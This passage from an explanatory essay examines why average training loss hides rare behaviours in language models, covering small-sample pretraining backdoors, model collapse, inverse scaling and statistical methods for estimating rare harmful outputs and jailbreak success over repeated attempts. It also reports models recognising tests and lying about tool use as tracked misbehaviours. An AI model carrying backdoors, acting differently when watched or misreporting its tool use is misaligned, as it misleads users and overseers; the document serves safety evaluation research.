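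Average loss would give developers no useful warning. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 10 nats higher than on ordinary text, the average training loss would rise by about 0.000016 nats. Under the Chinchilla constants, about 0.03 percent more compute would offset that rise. Validation loss would be even less useful, because ordinary held-out text doesn't contain the trigger. Standard benchmarks don't contain it either, and the poisoned fine-tuned models scored about as well on them as unpoisoned ones.

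Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, so 250 examples might not be enough for more complicated ones. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full post-training of a modern chatbot, so it is unclear how serious the threat is for deployed systems.

### When model-written text replaces human text

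Rare content can also disappear without anyone choosing to remove it. Models write a growing share of the text on the web, and developers also use them to generate training text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a series of small language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly narrow and faulty text. The researchers called this process model collapse.

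A simple calculation shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose each model learns exactly how often every fact appears in its training text, then writes a new dataset of the same size by drawing facts at random with those frequencies. A fact mentioned r times will appear r times on average in the next dataset, but the number varies. The fact has a probability of about e^(−r) of not appearing at all, in which case it can't appear in any later dataset either.

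| Mentions in the human text | Lost after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

The dataset stays the same size but becomes less varied. After five generations, the surviving facts that began with one mention have almost four each on average.

Real models would probably lose rare facts faster, because they often fail to learn them in the first place. Developers also commonly restrict sampling to the more likely tokens, which removes more of the tail.

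Models do much better if developers keep the human text. Even in the 2024 experiments, the models got only slightly worse when their training data still included 10 percent of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) either replaced the old data with new text in each generation or added the new text to it. Test loss rose over the generations when they replaced the data, but not when they added to it.

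They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the n-th generation adds only 1/n² as much as the first, so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

As text is added to a dataset, a rare fact in the original human text makes up a smaller share of it, but the number of times the fact is mentioned doesn't fall. In the poisoning experiments, the number of examples mattered more than their share. If the same is true of rare facts, keeping the original text should protect many of them. The comparison is imperfect because the added text might contradict a rare fact, whereas the ordinary text in a poisoned dataset doesn't contain the secret trigger.

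Avoiding collapse is also a lower standard than matching a model trained entirely on human text. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extends Hutter's lookup table to text missing its rarest items. The learner's error then stops falling at a level set by the missing items, however much of this text it sees. In the earlier worked example, a model trained on 100 million tokens lacked the patterns needed for 8.2 percent of tokens. A second model trained only on the first one's output could never get below that share, whereas more human text would keep lowering it.

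Synthetic text doesn't have to lose rare content in this way. A model that rewords human documents, as in part of the Nemotron-CC collection, can carry over facts it would never have produced unprompted. But developers would need to test rare facts separately to find out whether they were carried over. Gerstgrasser and colleagues judged their language models by average test loss, which could stay stable while the rarest facts disappeared.

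## Forecasting capabilities and failures from average loss

Before paying to train a model, developers want to know what it will be able to do. They usually forecast its average loss and use that to predict its test scores. This works fairly well for an average over many tests, less well for single tests, and worst for rare inputs, which hardly affect the average loss.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

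Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters to test such forecasts. The first step is to fit a scaling law to the losses of small models and extend it to the planned amount of compute. The second is to fit a curve that relates loss, L, to the average error rate on a set of tests:

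Err(L) = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. Under this formula, each further 0.01-nat reduction in loss lowers the error rate by slightly more than the last.

Gadre and colleagues predicted the losses of two larger models to within 0.7 percent, using 300 times less compute than the largest run needed. Predicting error rates took more compute, a twentieth of what the larger models used. They predicted the average error rate on 17 tests to within 0.05 percent of its true value for one model and 3.6 percent for the other. The 0.05 percent figure was partly luck, because leaving the largest model out of the fit for error rates raised it to 10.6 percent.

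Meta used a similar method for its flagship Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the model's final score.

Held and colleagues got the method to work on MMLU, which some researchers had considered unpredictable. Scale explained 28 percent of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the right option, and 61 percent when they scored the letter together with the text of the answer. The new format hardly changed the best accuracy. A curve relating loss to accuracy then also fitted models from three outside families.

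### Averages and single tests

Gadre and colleagues predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tests to within 3 percent, but their forecasts for single tests were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, they were off by 26 to 82 percent, depending on the training data. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average of tests, just as they do in an average of tokens.

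The 17 tests were also a favourable selection. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points better than guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

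Some of this irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. CommonsenseQA had no steady trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but a clear one in a second group's, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second group's models, probably because their losses were too similar to reveal one.

Validation sets weight kinds of text differently, so the choice of set can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on the RedPajama dataset with models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on computer code. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so a C4 model with the same loss on code as a RedPajama model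 is probably better in most other ways.

The link between loss and ability is much tighter if the training data stay the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve on each test, whether they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on the same regularity in *Small-Scale Experiments*, but add that researchers may not know in advance which abilities go with a given loss. Even a curve shared by all models can bend sharply just beyond the largest one measured.

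Forecasts improve when they use more than average loss. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a model's test accuracy from token probabilities and from the model's scores during the first fifth of its training. Across 66 tests, the network's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for curves based on average loss, even though the curves used the true future loss.

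Most of that improvement came from the earlier scores. Across the ten tests or groups of tests with separately reported figures, the average error was 3.6 points for the loss-based curves, 2.1 for a network given only past scores, and 1.8 for one also given token probabilities. A network given past scores and average loss did worse than one given past scores alone. Token losses therefore contain some useful information that averaging discards, but a test's past scores are more useful.

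### What the GPT-4 forecast left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. The forecast used the formula

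−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The logarithm gives hard problems a lot of weight. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts adds 9.2 to the sum, while one that it solves nine times in ten adds 0.1. But such low rates are hard to measure. In 1,000 attempts at the harder problem, the model would probably never succeed, so the measured rate would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

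OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI writes that the predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

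The forecast thus left out the 9 percent of problems where GPT-4 was most likely to show an ability that smaller models lacked. OpenAI hypothesized that the same law holds for those problems but had no way to check. The forecast's main error was on the easiest problems, where failures should have been rarest.

### Why an average curve can't reveal a tail trend

Suppose that 99 percent of tokens have a reducible loss of 1.0 nats, which falls as C^(−0.1), where C is compute relative to today's. The other 1 percent have a reducible loss of 2.0 nats, which falls only as C^(−0.02). The average reducible loss is now 1.010. After a thousandfold increase in compute it will be

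0.99 × 1000^(−0.1) + 0.01 × 2 × 1000^(−0.02) = 0.496 + 0.017 ≈ 0.514

The table compares this with two other possibilities for the rare tokens.

| Rare tokens | Their reducible loss after the increase | Average reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Improve as fast as common ones | 1.00 | 0.506 |
| Improve slowly, as C^(−0.02) | 1.74 | 0.514 |
| Don't improve at all | 2.00 | 0.516 |

The last two averages, for slow improvement and none, differ by 0.0026 nats. Adding the Chinchilla floor of 1.7 nats would bring the total loss to about 2.21 nats, so an error of 0.7 percent, like Gadre and colleagues', would be about 0.015 nats. That is about six times the difference between the last two averages and larger than the difference between the first and last rows. Such an error could hide an increase in the rare tokens' reducible loss from 2.0 to 3.3 nats.

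A more precise fit to the average wouldn't help much. In the slow case, a single power law drawn through the first and last points stays within about 0.0007 nats of the true average everywhere between them, so the two groups wouldn't be visible in the curve. Rare tokens would eventually dominate the loss and flatten the curve, but they wouldn't make up half of the reducible loss until compute had grown by a factor of about 10^21.

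Measuring the rare group directly is much easier. If the losses of single rare tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.03. The difference between 1.74 and 2.00 is almost nine times as large. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be greater, but a modest test set would still be enough. We could also use it to see the ratio of rare-token loss to common-token loss rise from 2 to 3.5.

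### How smooth loss becomes a sudden change

A good forecast of a model's loss on a group can still give a poor forecast of what the model can do on that group, partly because many tests measure only whether the right answer comes first. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the probability of the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its loss falls by 0.20 nats and a model that picks the likelier answer goes from wrong to right. If the probability then rises to 0.95, the loss falls by another 0.55 nats but the model's answer doesn't change.

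*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) criticises cross-entropy for ignoring how the correct token ranks against the others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability on the wrong options, which the loss on the right one doesn't determine. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports models whose benchmark scores kept improving even as overfitting raised their validation loss, because the right options still became more likely relative to the wrong ones.

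Tasks with many steps have a different problem. If an answer consists of n tokens, all of which must be right, and the loss on each is L, the chance of success is

e^(−nL)

This is a special case of Gadre and colleagues' formula, with ε = k = 1 and γ = n.

| Loss per token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
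| 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 88% | 29% |

The loss halves with each row. The last column seems to stay flat for several rows, and then the ability appears quite suddenly. Someone who tested only the first three models might conclude that models could not learn the task.

One rare step can make most attempts at a long task fail. Suppose 99 of 100 steps each succeed 99.9 percent of the time, but the last requires an unusual command that the model gets right only 5 percent of the time. The whole task succeeds 4.5 percent of the time. Perfecting all 99 ordinary steps would raise the task's success rate to 5 percent, while getting the rare step right 50 percent of the time would raise it to 45 percent.

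The formula assumes that any single mistake causes failure and that mistakes are independent. A model that can test its work and try again will do better than the formula predicts, so it is at best a rough guide for AI agents. Lourie and colleagues also cite research in which some abilities still appeared suddenly when measured with a smoother score.

### Tasks that got worse as loss fell

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The contest drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time, so the questions were rarely ambiguous.

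In one task, models had to copy a sentence that contained a spelling mistake, but larger models corrected the mistake more often. In another, they had to begin a famous quotation and end it differently. Getting better at predicting ordinary text makes both tasks harder, because ordinary text is usually spelled correctly and usually gives famous quotations their original endings. Requests for the opposite are rare in training data, so a model can lower its average loss by learning the common pattern more firmly, even if it gets worse at the exceptions.

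Hindsight Neglect, another winning task, misled models in a different way. The model had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples, good bets won and bad bets lost. The final question broke that pattern, and larger models were more likely than smaller ones to judge the bet by its result rather than its odds.

Many of these trends later reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell at first, then recovered in the largest model. One task improved throughout, and four still got worse. Putting a single solved example in the prompt stopped the decline on those four.

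Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that resembles the real one, and that only larger models learn to distinguish the two. On several tasks where performance fell and then recovered with scale, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect, but McKenzie and colleagues show that it corrected a misspelling it had been asked to copy. Extrapolating from small models can therefore get even the direction of change wrong.

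### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found inverse scaling in ordinary tests as well. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes from four families of models that answer questions about images. Larger models usually had better overall scores, but in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on narrower groups of questions, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

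Much of this could be chance. Only 133 of the cases, 1.3 percent of the total, were statistically significant before correcting for the number of comparisons. A 5 percent significance test could have produced more even if all the models had been equally good. The largest gaps are harder to attribute to chance. On 150 questions about fitting pieces into a picture, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 84 percent right and one with 30 billion got 60 percent. The larger model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters also scored 22 points below the small one. A second model family also had trouble with this kind of question.

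*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small language models averaged 66 percent and large ones 42 percent. Part of that gap results from selecting problems on which small models did better.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a more worrying failure that only some scoring methods reveal. They asked models to forecast quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then suddenly stop growing, such as infections in an epidemic. Each forecast gave a range of values with probabilities. In simulated epidemics, models with better general test scores made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 across 27 models. When growth was steady and followed by the same kind of crash, models with better test scores made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.61.

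The more capable models detected the accelerating growth but extrapolated it too far, mainly in their high estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation, but then gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

In forecasts about a strategy game, capability correlated at −0.42 with a score that took the whole range into account and at +0.45 with one based on yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a city's treasury will grow, has a maximum penalty, so a wildly high estimate is penalized no more than a slightly wrong one. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score. Which one is better depends on the use. In historical measles data, the capable models' high estimates were closer to the actual epidemic peaks but too high in the many ordinary seasons.

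### Weights for a forecast

A forecast for a particular use should start with a separate curve for each group of inputs, convert each group's predicted loss into accuracy, and only then combine the groups:

forecast = Σ v_g A_g(L_g)

L_g is the predicted loss on group g, A_g is the curve that maps that group's loss to its accuracy, and v_g is the group's share of the intended use. There is no special reason to weight the groups by their shares of the training data, w_g, here.

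Averaging losses before converting them to success rates gives a different result from converting them first, because success rate isn't a linear function of loss. If a task needs ten correct tokens, and half the requests have a loss of 0.01 per token while the other half have 0.5, the success rates are 90 and 0.7 percent, which average about 46 percent. Averaging the losses first gives 0.255 per token, which converts to a success rate of only 8 percent.

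Weighting the loss can also make a hidden trend visible. In the two-group example, suppose the rare tokens are a regional variety of English and the model is for a service whose users write 20 percent of their text in it. The weighted reducible loss then falls from 1.20 to 0.75 nats if the rare group improves, but only to 0.80 if it doesn't. This gap of 0.05 nats is 20 times the gap in the unweighted loss and about three times an error of 0.7 percent.

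Larger weights also magnify uncertainty. If the researchers estimate the rare group's exponent at 0.02 plus or minus 0.02, the weighted forecast ranges from 0.70 to 0.80. Reporting only 0.75 would hide the possibility of no improvement. With the original weights, the same uncertainty moves the average by less than 0.005 nats, so the average looks far more certain than anyone's knowledge of the rare group.

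Small groups need error ranges that account for the limited number of both test questions and training runs. Held and colleagues interpret a difference in slopes only if resampling the data shows that its sign is statistically significant. Hu and colleagues' network predicts a range as well as a single value, and its 80 percent ranges contained the true score 78 percent of the time.

Forecasting from small models can add another error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't fit a reliable scaling law with 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to fit an accurate one.

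When a group has too little data to fit its own trend, researchers can borrow information from similar groups. But pulling a rare dialect's slope towards the average largely assumes that the dialect improves at a similar rate to the other groups, which is what the forecast is supposed to find out. If the groups differ, a wide forecast range reflects the uncertainty better.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning time

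All these methods start from pretraining loss, but many recent gains came after pretraining. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and scores often improve with more reasoning. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes this inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, as a separate axis of scale. Pretraining loss doesn't measure it, and Gadre and colleagues list post-training among the things their forecasts leave out.

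Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but a forecast based only on K3's pretraining loss would have given both models the same score.

A model with lower pretraining loss can perform worse after further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) documents cases in which longer pretraining led to worse performance after fine-tuning. In Merrill and colleagues' simulated epidemics, post-training increased forecast errors at least tenfold in 41 percent of cases for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and in 63 percent for one with 405 billion.

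More reasoning doesn't reliably fix such problems. In the strategy-game forecasts, the inverse trend was stronger among models that reasoned before answering (−0.56 instead of −0.42). *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructs tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

Developers can also fit curves for reinforcement learning and reasoning time, but they would need separate curves for rare groups. Reinforcement learning relies on tasks whose answers a computer or another model can check, so progress on programming may do little to predict performance on a dialect or an obscure medical question.

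An accuracy forecast also doesn't show how a model fails. Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions at least 30 times and measured how much of the error came from inconsistent answers rather than a repeated mistake. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. A test that asks each question once can easily miss a failure that appears in only some of a model's answers.

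## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

Some failures are so rare that a test with a few thousand questions will probably miss them, but they will happen once millions of people use the model. Before releasing a model, researchers can estimate in several ways how often these failures will occur.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So if n independent tests find no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

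After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day. Lowering this upper bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results, and the true rate may be far lower. It assumes that the tests resemble real requests and that the grader, the person or program that checks the answers, detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

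A failure can be rare because only an unusual input causes it, or because an ordinary input causes it in very few answers. The wrong dose of medicine in the earlier example is the second kind. Elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows a given behaviour, helps separate the two.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a single test, and so will one that does it once in 10 million. The first is a much stronger warning. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this extra information to forecast failures that a test never saw:

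1. They draw test queries from the same distribution as the queries the model will face after release.
2. They measure each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is very negative for tiny probabilities and large for those near 1.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
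5. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries after release, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, under which −log p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power law in n.

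In an invented example, the riskiest 1 percent of test queries have a p of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have a p of at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. The forecast assumes that each further factor of ten also shrinks it by a third.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
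| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Someone who asked the 1,000 test queries once each would almost certainly see no failure at all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers.

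The new method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores (the log-normal baseline) was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The baseline's forecasts were also too low in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method, and underestimates give developers false reassurance.

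The baseline has the same weakness as average loss, since ordinary queries largely determine the shape of its curve. In forecasts of how many queries would exceed a set probability, enlarging the test from 100 to 1,000 queries raised the baseline's error from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. The new method's error fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76.

The errors also varied widely around their average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. These were probably mistakes about very small probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02.

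Part of the error comes from relying on only ten queries. The riskiest of 1,000 test queries could, by chance, be of a kind that occurs anywhere from once in 270 queries to once in 40,000 (the 95 percent range). The line's slope depends heavily on this chance variation.

The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests means extending the line over a factor of a million, and a bend anywhere in that range would make the forecast wrong.

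Small risks can add up across many queries, even if no single query is especially risky. With 500,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test queries, their method again had a smaller error than the baseline, at 1.3 orders of magnitude against 2.5.

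### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The probability of one fixed sentence is only a rough proxy for the probability of any harmful answer, because a model can express the same information in many ways. Measuring the real rate by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones takes a lot of compute. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of the rate takes about a million answers.

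Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, which means drawing rare cases more often than they occur and correcting for it with weights. Their method starts from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. The researchers sample k answers to one query from the modified model and have a judge, another model, decide whether each is harmful. The estimate for the original model is

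(1/k) Σ [P(x_i) / Q(x_i)] h(x_i)

where x_i is the i-th answer, P and Q are the probabilities that the original and modified models give it, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the modified one does so once in five, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the modified model. Among 500 samples from the modified model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise, or 2,500 times as many.

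In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Real weights vary greatly from one answer to the next, which makes the estimate noisier than in the example. The figure is also limited because they compared 500 to 1,000 weighted samples with only 10,000 ordinary ones, too few to measure much rarer answers accurately.

The modified model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are stories, but the modified model writes such a story only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 500 would almost certainly contain none, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the occasional run that did contain one, its large weight would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The formula is right on average, but a single run can be misleading without any visible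 sign.

### From one answer to 10,000

Angell and colleagues also showed how much you can miss by checking only one answer per question. They asked five models 313 harmful questions from a standard benchmark, without special wording to get around refusals. They first took each model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each question.

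| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' safety ranking changed with the number of samples per question. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples.

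Counts like those in the last column are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63 percent of perfectly safe questions would seem to have at least one harmful answer among 10,000. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge did better. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it can't have made many more than one mistake per 50,000 answers.

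Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 percent for the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when someone asks the same thing in different words.

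The researchers then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so most questions probably had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk of entirely new questions would be harder.

This method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering.

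### Rare inputs

Importance sampling can also search for rare inputs, but it works less well for this purpose. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no such input and estimated the rate as zero.

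Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. If a tenth of cases pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, six thresholds are enough to reach a one-in-a-million event. The method searches over the model's internal activations, which vary continuously, instead of over texts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry to language models.

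Parulekar and Liu compared their method with an earlier one that tends to overestimate. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better for two of the three models and nearly tied for the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the earlier method could do better. The best choice therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm, which depends on how severe the failure is.

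### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

People can send the same request again if a model refuses. Earlier researchers had found that, as the number of attempts grows, the share of harmful requests that a model has resisted every time falls roughly as a power law. They found the same for the share of mathematics problems that a model has failed to solve in every attempt. That is odd, because for any single request the decline should be exponential. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is

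(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the decline is exponential for each request and explained why the average behaves differently. Requests with a high p drop out quickly. After k attempts, those that remain are mostly the ones with p below about 1/k. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, then the share still unbroken after k attempts is roughly proportional to

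k^(−b)

This calculation is much the same as the one for Hutter's lookup table, with requests in place of features and attempts in place of training examples. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the success rates have this kind of tail near zero.

The table compares two invented sets of requests, both with an average success rate of 23 percent per attempt. Every request in one set has that success rate, while the rates in the other vary widely, with b = 0.3.

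| Attempts | Still unbroken, equal rates | Still unbroken, varied rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | Almost none | 22% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 11% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 6% |

Trying each request only once isn't enough to distinguish the two sets. Someone who assumed equal failure rates would expect nearly every request to fail at least once within 100 attempts. In the varied set, each tenfold increase in attempts produces failures in only about half of the requests that haven't yet failed, and new failures keep appearing long after testing seems to have found them all.

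Schaeffer and colleagues found such a tail for most of the models in their data, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It was the easiest model to break and did not follow a power law, because every harmful request eventually worked on it and no resistant requests remained to slow the decline.

Extreme-value forecasts depend on the upper end of the distribution of elicitation probabilities, because when many people each ask once, most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The results of repeated attempts at a single request depend on the lower end, specifically on how many requests have probabilities near zero.

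The distribution of success rates can also improve forecasts. On artificial data with a known exponent, fitting the distribution estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the average curve. However, the fit needs an assumption about requests that never succeeded in testing, because after 10,000 failed attempts, a success rate of one in a million looks the same as a rate of zero. If some requests never work, the curve will level off and the forecast will be too high.

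### Replaying past conversations

Test questions that researchers invent may not resemble what people ask. OpenAI has a large supply of real conversations, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses them:

1. They pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one.
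2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A grader model checks the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to see whether the forecast was right.

They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, made-up facts and lying about tool use. They made forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, and applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

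A realistic setting matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to distinguish tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of conversations from ordinary test sets.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 right. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the usual test got 16.

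Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast can score well just by getting their order roughly right. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulated rates correlate with the actual ones at about 0.88, and the previous model's rates do almost as well, at about 0.87.

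Overall, the simulation did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as last time. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful for behaviours like these, but developers can't know in advance which ones they will be.

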